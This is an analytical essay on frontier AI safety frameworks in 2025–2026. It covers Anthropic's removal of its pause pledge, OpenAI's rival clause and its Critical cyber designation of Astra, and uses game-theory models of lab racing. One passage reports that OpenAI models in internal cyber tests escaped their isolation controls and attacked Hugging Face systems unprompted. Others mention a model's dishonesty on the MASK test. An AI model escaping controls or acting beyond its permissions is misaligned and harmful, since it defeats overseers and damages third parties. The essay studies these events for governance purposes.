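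For the Seoul deadline, *q* was close to 1, because anyone could look for a framework on a company's website. Writing one takes fairly little work. If missing the deadline saved a company 1 unit instead of 10, a loss of trust worth only 0.11 a period would be enough to make it publish. The six signatories that published nothing must therefore have expected to lose very little, or seen a bigger drawback to publishing than the work of writing. For example, a framework can restrict later releases, and a law may eventually make it binding.

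A company's audience also affects *v*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. It also warns that such assessments may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for show.

### What the deadline did not guarantee

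The deadline made it easy to check whether a company had published a framework, but a company could meet it with a very weak one. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Their absence isn't necessarily a breach, because the Seoul text also allowed companies to define thresholds in other ways, for example by estimating risk. The promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous is a clearer test. Only six frameworks include conditions for halting both development and deployment. Five include conditions for halting one or the other, and Cohere's includes neither.

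The frameworks don't cover the same dangers. Google DeepMind's covers five, including harmful manipulation and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's focuses more on everyday harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Cohere excludes AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, arguing that research into those risks is still immature.

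Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework combining the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored just over 50%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development.

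The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since those industries have had decades to develop their rules. A company also earns points for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but these problems do not easily explain the gap between 34% and 8% among companies that had all met the same deadline.

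Having a framework also does not ensure that a company does well on safety overall. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on more than their frameworks, gave failing grades to xAI, which had published a framework; Mistral, which had promised one but not published it; and DeepSeek, which had promised nothing.

A company can also rewrite its framework after the deadline. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, and a new version can be stronger or weaker than the last. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version in August 2025 left them out. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had released Grok 4 a month earlier, and that the model's cyber abilities exceeded the draft thresholds. The documents don't show whether xAI dropped the thresholds for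 that reason.

xAI's final version did contain one exact rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models are honest. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a coding model, because such models often act on their own. The rule did not stop the release, but it gave outsiders a number to compare with the model's score, which a promise of "adequate" honesty would not have done.

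## Anthropic's pause pledge and its removal

Anthropic openly rewrote its best-known promise, whereas OpenAI kept the wording of its compute pledge and disputed what it meant. In September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. The pledge never led to a pause, and Anthropic removed it in February 2026, arguing that it had begun to harm the company's safety work.

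### How the wording changed

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they were, with each level requiring stronger safeguards than the one below. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about such models.

The table compares the wording before and after the main changes. The pause sentence appears in a critical post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Most of the rest comes from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

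| Subject | Before | After | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Named tests that the board approved in advance | "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds" | October 2024 |
| Tests for the next level | Anthropic would define them before it reached the current level | Promise dropped | March 2025 |
| Insiders whom ASL-3 security need not stop | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders | May 2025 |
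| Missing safeguards | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | No general duty to pause | February 2026 |
| Security against states | Expected at higher levels | A recommendation that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone | February 2026 |

The October 2024 change made it harder for outsiders to check the tests. Before it, a reader could ask whether a model had passed a named test, but afterwards the reader had to judge whether Anthropic's argument was good and what counted as "sufficiently" far from danger. Anthropic's reasons were that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that a fixed list could miss new dangers. It also found that testing every three months led teams to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. An affirmative case can be stricter than a fixed test,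 because a lab that knows little about its model can't make such a case.

The May 2025 change is harder to defend. ASL-3 security no longer had to stop skilled employees from stealing a model, even employees acting alone. Anthropic argued that theft was not the main danger at that level, because few employees had the skill to steal a model, while a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) could give many people dangerous biological knowledge. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed part of the standard the same month it had to meet it, when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, gives another explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalls that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such employees, and says that stopping them in the time available was unrealistic.

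Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated what Anthropic planned to do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model became a recommendation. Anthropic also dropped a requirement that, once its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it explain in writing how it had reduced the resulting risks. It promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did.

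The old pledge also allowed exceptions. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second extended this to cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

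Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and changed the threshold for automated AI research. If AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have halved, Anthropic would not count that as crossing the threshold, because nothing would suggest that progress was about to speed up. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must now share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 people, rather than all regular staff, which leaves fewer employees able to notice if the public version is misleading.

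### What Anthropic promised instead

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must estimate the overall danger, explain whether the benefits justify it, and disclose important departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

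Outside review is automatic only for significantly redacted reports on highly capable models. Since April 2026, the Trust can also demand a review, public or private. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and in a public review they can publish their disagreements, including over the redactions. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky defends the high threshold for automatic review on the grounds that such reviews are new and few organisations are qualified to do them. He also argues that an unfair reviewer could do great damage, because Anthropic couldn't answer in public without revealing secrets. He concedes that automatic review should ideally start earlier.

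Anthropic has arranged some reviews before it was required to. METR examined part of the August 2026 report, and Anthropic made no redactions, although it could have vetoed the review, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

In that report, Anthropic also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its own verdict from February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The policy required Anthropic to report noteworthy lapses, but outsiders would have struggled to discover this one. The disclosure is good evidence that Risk Reports can be more than publicity. Karnofsky admits that nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good, but he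 expects readers to apply pressure by comparing one company's reports with another's.

The other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets graded but non-binding goals. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't achieve it. Anthropic announced that by April 2026 it had met two of the goals, by launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how keeping data differently could improve its safeguards. Neither was a hard test of the system, since a company can launch a project without achieving anything. Anthropic then replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

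Anthropic completed a harder goal on 6 October 2026. In February it had set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. It compared an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September. The system did better in 23 of 24 tests and found weaknesses within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*.

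This is close to a useful public goal because it had a date, a standard that depended on other people's performance, and a real chance of failure. However, Anthropic ran the comparison and graded itself. Its success also doesn't show how it would treat a goal it could meet only by delaying a profitable model.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and he began pressing for the rewrite in February 2025. He says he never expected such policies to produce a long voluntary pause. He hoped they would push companies to build safeguards, give legislators working practices to copy, and help people agree about the dangers.

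The policy did push Anthropic to build safeguards when the target was achievable. ASL-3 required models to resist jailbreaks that drew out help with chemical and biological weapons. To meet this requirement, Anthropic had to run filters cheaply on live products, handle complaints when they blocked innocent requests, decide which customers to exempt, and ensure that other companies selling its models used the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and a public goal gave the staff in charge of the policy a reason to insist. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved the same robustness without it, but he is less sure that the result was worth the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on the post that about ten hours of work could still jailbreak any model, though he said he might be wrong.

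The higher levels had the opposite effect. Staff generally understood them to require protection against theft by states, and Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that the company would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline moved. He compares this to a 5K, where a runner gets a better time by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

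Unreachable requirements also affected how Anthropic assessed its models. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He was responsible for changing the policy, so his account of the pressure is well informed, but it also helps justify his decision.

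Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have achieved much. A lab may lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can prove that the model is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 for that reason. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic gave a similar account of its biology tests, adding that more powerful models are available by the time a long study is finished. A company that paused when it could prove neither safety nor danger might look alarmist, and its rivals could use the time to catch up and recruit its staff. Karnofsky accepts that pausing unilaterally could sometimes be right, but says he can't specify in advance when.

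Anthropic could have kept the pledge until it had to pause and then used the exit. Karnofsky argues this would have been worse, because other companies would have learned that a lab could scrap its promises as soon as they became inconvenient. In the meantime, safety teams would have had two incompatible plans to follow.

### How a costly trigger changes the verdict

The pressure that Karnofsky describes doesn't require anyone to lie. Suppose that a lab's evidence gives a probability *p* that its model has crossed a threshold. If the model has crossed it and the lab doesn't declare this, the lab loses *L*, for instance through an accident that stronger safeguards would have prevented. Declaring costs *K* in delay and extra safeguards, whether or not the model has really crossed. The lab declares when

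*pL* > *K*,

or in other words when *p* is greater than *K*/*L*. With *L* at 10, a lab facing a cost of 2 declares once the probability passes 20%. At a cost of 8, it waits until the probability passes 80%.

To see what this does to the results, suppose that across many models every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally common.

| | *K* = 2 | *K* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability needed before the lab declares | 20% | 80% |
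| Models over the threshold that the lab doesn't declare | 4% | 64% |
| Models under the threshold that the lab declares anyway | 64% | 4% |
| Chance that an undeclared model is over the threshold | 10% | 40% |

At the higher cost, the lab fails to declare nearly two-thirds of the models that have crossed the threshold. Its reassurances are also less informative. When the lab says a model has not crossed, there is still a 40% chance that it has.

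The model also shows why achievable targets lead to work. Below the cut-off the lab says nothing and expects to lose *pL*, and above it the lab pays *K*, so its average loss is

*K* − *K*²/(2*L*).

This comes to 4.8 when *K* is 8 and 1.8 when *K* is 2. The lab will therefore prepare safeguards in advance to cut *K* from 8 to 2 if preparing costs less than the difference of 3. ASL-3 resembles a case where preparing costs 2, since Anthropic prepared the safeguards and then acted on uncertain evidence. If preparing costs 5, the lab doesn't prepare and still needs 80% certainty before it will declare anything, which resembles Karnofsky's description of the higher levels.

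Expensive safeguards should require strong evidence, so a high standard of proof isn't always a distortion. It becomes one when the lab has less to lose from a mistake than the public does. If *K* is 8 and the public would lose 40 but the lab only 10, the public would want a declaration once the probability of a crossing reached 20%, while the lab would wait until 80%. Raising the lab's loss to 40, for example through penalties for hiding a crossing, would lower its cut-off to 20% without weakening the safeguards. Anthropic instead lowered *K*, which can make declarations just as honest but means that less happens after each one.

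### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Events in 2026 partly test this model. Version 3.0's threshold for automated AI research was close to the highest threshold in the old policy, which staff had associated with security against states. Crossing it now commits Anthropic to security research, closer monitoring of its own work, and Risk Reports that outsiders review, but not to a pause. *K* has therefore fallen, and Anthropic should be readier to declare that it has crossed the threshold.

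On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (reported in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Eight days earlier, it had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The model predicts such a declaration, but AI was also speeding up research over those months, so stronger evidence could explain it just as well. The share sale may also have contributed, because a company that hides a serious risk from investors can face lawsuits, which raises *L*.

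Anthropic's August report fits the model less well. The threshold was a doubling, and the public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's work that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November.

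Even after removing the pause pledge, Anthropic told the public something more reassuring than what it wrote privately. The difference was small, and the public statement may have been literally true. But it shows that Anthropic still had reasons to stay below a threshold. Declaring one crossed could still bring a compulsory review or alarm investors. Readers also can't judge the November decision, because it rests on forecasts that Anthropic hasn't published. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

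The declaration also exposed a gap in the policy. Automatic review applies only to reports on "highly capable" models, and Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses this threshold. But Anthropic declared the threshold met based on future models, a day after saying, with some uncertainty, that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having any model that triggers an automatic review, so the Trust would have to demand a review.

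### What the critics say Anthropic broke

Most critics of version 3.0 don't argue that Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects that people had relied on it. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold the company to it. When someone complained online that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic evidently had not read the policy.

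Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued that a commitment is useful only if others can rely on it when conditions turn unfavourable. He said that Anthropic and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. If he is right, Anthropic benefited from the pledge without ever pausing under it.

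Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that the early text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He agreed the policy had played some role in recruitment. But he thought critics had taken Hubinger's remark out of context, and he disputed the point about regulation because Anthropic had hoped its policy would make similar rules easier to pass. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

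Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to break the pledge. But he concludes that the policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent", because the company has shown that it will revise whatever becomes too burdensome. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he quotes, could recall almost no case of any AI company keeping a promise to make a large sacrifice for safety later.

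A promise that its maker can revise may still be worth something. A lab will keep such a promise only if doing so costs less than openly revising it and less than the expected cost of breaking it. Suppose that revising it would cost the lab $60 million in lost trust and internal argument, and that the expected cost of breaking it is $150 million. The lab will then accept a delay that costs $40 million, but not one that costs $100 million. Anthropic kept its pledge when that meant building its ASL-3 safeguards, which was less expensive, but dropped it when the company expected the cost to become enormous. This supports the critics on the promise that mattered most to them, but not the claim that the policy never bound Anthropic.

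The most useful disagreement between Karnofsky and the critics is about how large *R* should be. Karnofsky reports that changing the policy took about a year of hard work, and he would like future revisions to be somewhat easier. He wants readers to ask whether a change is good, without presuming that loosening a promise is wrong. Mowshowitz thinks people's anger at broken commitments was what enforced them. If the anger subsides, the next promise will be easier to revise, and outsiders should trust it less from the day Anthropic makes it.

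Karnofsky treats the lack of political support for strict regulation as a fact that Anthropic has to plan around. I.M.J. McInnis objected that frontier labs help to create or destroy that support, and that a company forced by competition to drop its safeguards should say so as loudly as it can.

### What would settle the argument

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, began with a negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exit, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because they thought using the exit would have given the company an incentive to claim that it was adding little to the danger, even if it was adding a lot. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other frontier lab explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way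 or covered its internal models.

They remained worried that Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that publishes a report admitting high risk and carries on may escape the scrutiny it would attract by breaking a pledge to pause. They also feared that other labs would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They thought Anthropic could have promised more while giving up little, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it released models above a certain level. That last criticism is the hardest to answer, because a company can promise a vote even when it is unsure about the right safeguards and under pressure from rivals.

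As the earlier comparison of rules and discretion showed, a fixed rule serves the public better when the lab's bias is larger than the uncertainty about which safeguards will prove right. Karnofsky thinks that the uncertainty is large and that Anthropic's staff are trying to do the right thing. His critics think that competition has made the company's bias large, whatever its staff intend. Anthropic kept precise promises about ASL-3, which it understands well, and became vaguer about higher levels, which it understands less. This is consistent with honest uncertainty, but it would also be consistent with a company keeping the promises that were easy to keep and dropping those that were hard to keep.

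Safeguards that are expensive but well understood can help tell these explanations apart. The research institute RAND has described in some detail the security needed to resist theft by states. RAND considers the highest level impossible for now, but Anthropic also declined to promise the level below, which Anthropic still recommends to the whole industry. Ignorance can't be the main reason. Anthropic says openly that the problem is what it would lose by acting alone, so a promise that depended on what rivals did might have fit its reasoning better than no promise.

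Anthropic's internal records would be more decisive. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the old policy's two thresholds for automated research. If its staff had privately put the chance that the model had crossed it at 10%, the old trigger was doing little harm. If they had put the chance at 60%, Karnofsky was right about the pressure, and Anthropic's earlier reassurances deserve less trust than it asked for. An outsider with access to those estimates could compare them with the company's rulings before and after February.

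A missed Roadmap goal would test his claim that embarrassment can motivate work as effectively as the threat of a pause. If Anthropic delayed a release to meet an important goal, or reported the failure and kept the goal unchanged, the softer system would look strong. If Anthropic mostly completed easy goals and rewrote hard ones, the critics would be right that it had given up something valuable.

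Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier lab would significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this. Mowshowitz expected much the same, and promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), although no pledge required it to.

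## OpenAI's rival clause and its first Critical model

Anthropic removed its pause pledge partly because it feared having to stop while its rivals continued. OpenAI had responded to the same fear ten months earlier, in April 2025, by adding a rival clause to its Preparedness Framework. If a competitor builds a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the clause lets OpenAI adjust its own. The framework's hardest test came in summer 2026, when OpenAI had to decide whether its model Astra had crossed the highest threshold for cybersecurity.

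### What the rival clause allows

The clause covers any rival that develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards than OpenAI has promised. OpenAI reasons that such a model would endanger the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its safeguards against that kind of danger, but only if it

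- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. The new version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work.

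The duty to announce a change is the most useful condition, because it rules out relaxing safeguards quietly. The other conditions give OpenAI a lot of discretion. Suppose a careless rival raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards and added another 0.2 percentage points, it could call the increase small, but five labs doing the same would add a full point. The promise to stay more protective than the rival only requires OpenAI to be slightly better than that rival. If safeguards were scored out of 100, a lab at 70 could drop to 21 if its rival was at 20.

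Rivals can also affect OpenAI's safeguards less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. It could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a similar model is already available elsewhere. The framework doesn't make clear when OpenAI would have to announce such a judgement as an adjustment.

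In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review of the new version, Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledged that other labs shared several of the faults he found, but he didn't accept this as an excuse: "Reality does not grade on a curve." That is a fair objection to comparing safeguards with a rival's, but it doesn't address OpenAI's point that a safeguard may protect fewer people once a rival has released the same capability without one.

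### Anthropic's clauses

The table compares OpenAI's clause with Anthropic's early exceptions and with the three commitments about competitors in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

| Clause | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency" | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Also when a rival is about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
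| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions |
| Anthropic, 2026: in the lead | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a "highly capable" model like Anthropic's | Anthropic must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary, while its lead lasts |
| Anthropic, 2026: careful rivals | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Anthropic must match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
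| Anthropic, 2026: a better safeguard | Strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

A duty to delay is more useful to outsiders than permission to relax, but Anthropic's duties will rarely apply. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant rivals and is 80% sure of each one's safeguards. If its doubts are independent, it can be only 41% sure of all four. To be 80% sure of all four, it would have to be about 95% sure of each. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Both duties also depend on its own judgment that a model is "highly capable".

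If three rivals are careful and one isn't, Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has a clear lead, so one reckless lab can release all the others from this commitment.

### When a conditional promise can hold

A simple game shows when a promise like "we will be careful if you are" can work. Two labs each choose between caution and racing. The table gives one lab's payoffs in two versions of the game, and the payoffs are symmetric for the other lab.

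| This lab's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Caution, in either version | 4 | 0 |
| Racing, if a lead is worth little compared with the danger | 3 | 1 |
| Racing, if a lead is worth a lot | 5 | 1 |

When a lead is worth little, each lab prefers caution as long as the other is cautious too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Let *q* be the probability that the rival will be cautious. The average payoff is 4*q* for caution and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) for racing, so the lab chooses caution if *q* is above one half. Two labs that both prefer caution can still race if neither is confident enough that the other will be cautious.

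Promises alone may not produce that confidence. Even a lab that intends to race gets a payoff of 3 instead of 1 if its rival is cautious, so it would make the same promise as a sincere lab. A rival that can see what the lab is doing doesn't have to rely on the promise.

When a lead is worth a lot, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Racing gives a lab one unit more whatever its rival does, so both labs race and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both were cautious. A conditional promise can't fix this if the labs choose only once, because a lab that believed its rival's promise would still do best by racing.

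It can work if the labs choose repeatedly and can catch each other. Suppose they choose every quarter, and a lab that discovers its rival racing will race forever afterwards. A lab that races secretly for *k* quarters gains 1 in each of them and then loses 3 in every later quarter. If it values each quarter at δ times the one before, it stays cautious when

δ^*k* ≥ 1/4.

With δ at 0.8, joint caution can be sustained as long as a breach is discovered within six quarters. The limit falls to two quarters with δ at 0.6, which might describe a lab that expects the race to end soon.

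### Which game the labs are in

Karnofsky's worry about pausing alone corresponds to the 0 in the table, which is the same in both versions of the game. The versions differ in whether a lab would still race if it were sure that its rivals had stopped. Karnofsky led the rewrite of a policy that describes the situation as "a collective action problem" and promises to delay if every rival is careful. That promise makes sense for a company that thinks its own preferences, at least, fit an assurance game. His prediction that no frontier lab would significantly slow down alone because of such a policy fits either game.

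Labs and their staff have called for joint restraint. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing frontier AI development as a whole. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that a coordinated plan might be coming soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards.

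These appeals suggest that the labs would rather all be careful than all race. But that is true in both versions of the game, so it doesn't show that a lab would keep its side of a pact. OpenAI's October paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls for government measures that "shift incentives" as well as collective action by labs. Such measures would help if racing is tempting whatever rivals do. In the table, a penalty of 2 for racing would make caution the better choice whether the rival is careful or races.

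Joint caution isn't always better for the labs, either. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested language models on an AI race game that other researchers had designed for human players. In each round, two companies earn 1.0 each if both are safe and 2.0 each if both are unsafe. If only one is safe, it earns 0.6 and the unsafe one earns 2.4. The race lasts nine rounds on average. The company that has made the most progress by the end wins 100, but unsafe rounds increase the chance that the winner loses everything.

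If that chance is at most 10%, two companies that are always unsafe expect about 61 each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always being safe. The unsafe companies expect only 27 each if the chance can reach 60%, and 7 if it can reach 90%. In the evolutionary model that Pham and colleagues used as a benchmark, always being unsafe is the most common strategy at the lowest risk. At the highest risk, the most common strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival, which is the simplest form of conditional promise. The labs' choice of game may therefore depend largely on how dangerous they think their models are.

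### Pacing without an agreement

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two profit-seeking labs could hold each other back without an agreement or government intervention. In their model, each lab chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. While the more advanced lab is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both labs' profits.

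A trailing lab adds no danger by catching up, because the risk depends only on the leader. In the equilibrium with restraint, the trailing lab therefore races while the leader decides how far ahead of safety to go. If the labs are level and have reached the limit of what is safe, they advance together at the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

This example uses invented figures to show when two labs would rather keep pace with safety research than race. Suppose that at full speed a lab's own progress raises its profits by 30% a year, while its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. If both race, each lab's profits grow by 20% a year. Safety research moves at half of full speed, so if both keep pace with it, each lab's profits grow by 10%. Racing adds 10 points of growth, so the labs prefer that both keep pace with safety research if the risk of disaster while racing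 is above 10% a year.

With future profits discounted at 25% a year and current profits set at 1, pacing is worth

1/(0.25 − 0.10) = 6.7.

Racing with a yearly risk of *h* is worth

1/(0.25 − 0.20 + *h*),

which is 10 at a risk of 5% and 4 at a risk of 20%.

Neither lab gains by breaking away, because the other would respond at once and both would be racing with almost no gap between them. But when the risk is between 10% and 15%, the labs may still race instead of pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 15%, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A lab with a lead would rather wait for safety research than stay ahead, even if its rival were racing to catch up, because it would give up only half of its own 30% growth by waiting.

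Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If that research moved at three-quarters of full speed, the two limits in the example would fall from 10% and 15% to 5% and 7.5%.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if a lab's progress stays secret until it releases a model. In the example, a lab that raced for six months while its rival kept to half speed would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The longer a lab can hide its progress, the more it gains by breaking away, so labs that want to pace each other need to know about unreleased models and have a common way to measure them. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has urged labs to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would help only with the models that labs disclose.

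The model leaves out harm to the public, which would give labs another reason to hold back if they cared about it. It has only two labs, and their choices don't affect the speed of safety research. When progress is secret, it also assumes that an AI model poses no danger until its release, which OpenAI found out in 2026 can be wrong.

### A break-in by an unreleased model

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke out of the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. California later sued OpenAI over the incident.

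OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, so its main failure was not using similar safeguards in its own research.

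The Preparedness Framework already covered some of this danger. For models at the High cybersecurity threshold, it required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before "large-scale internal deployment". It is debatable whether a large test counts as deployment. OpenAI's monitoring had focused on the models its staff used and on its most advanced training, which it considered the riskiest work.

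Astra took no part in the break-in, but within weeks OpenAI had to apply its framework to a potentially Critical model for the first time. On 7 August, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet new security requirements. On 18 August it announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and on 1 September it declared Astra Critical.

### How OpenAI applied its own rules

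A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests, it took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

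OpenAI interpreted the vague term against its own interest, when it could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not "many" systems. This is evidence that it was not simply looking for a way to stay below the threshold.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed the rules for what came next.

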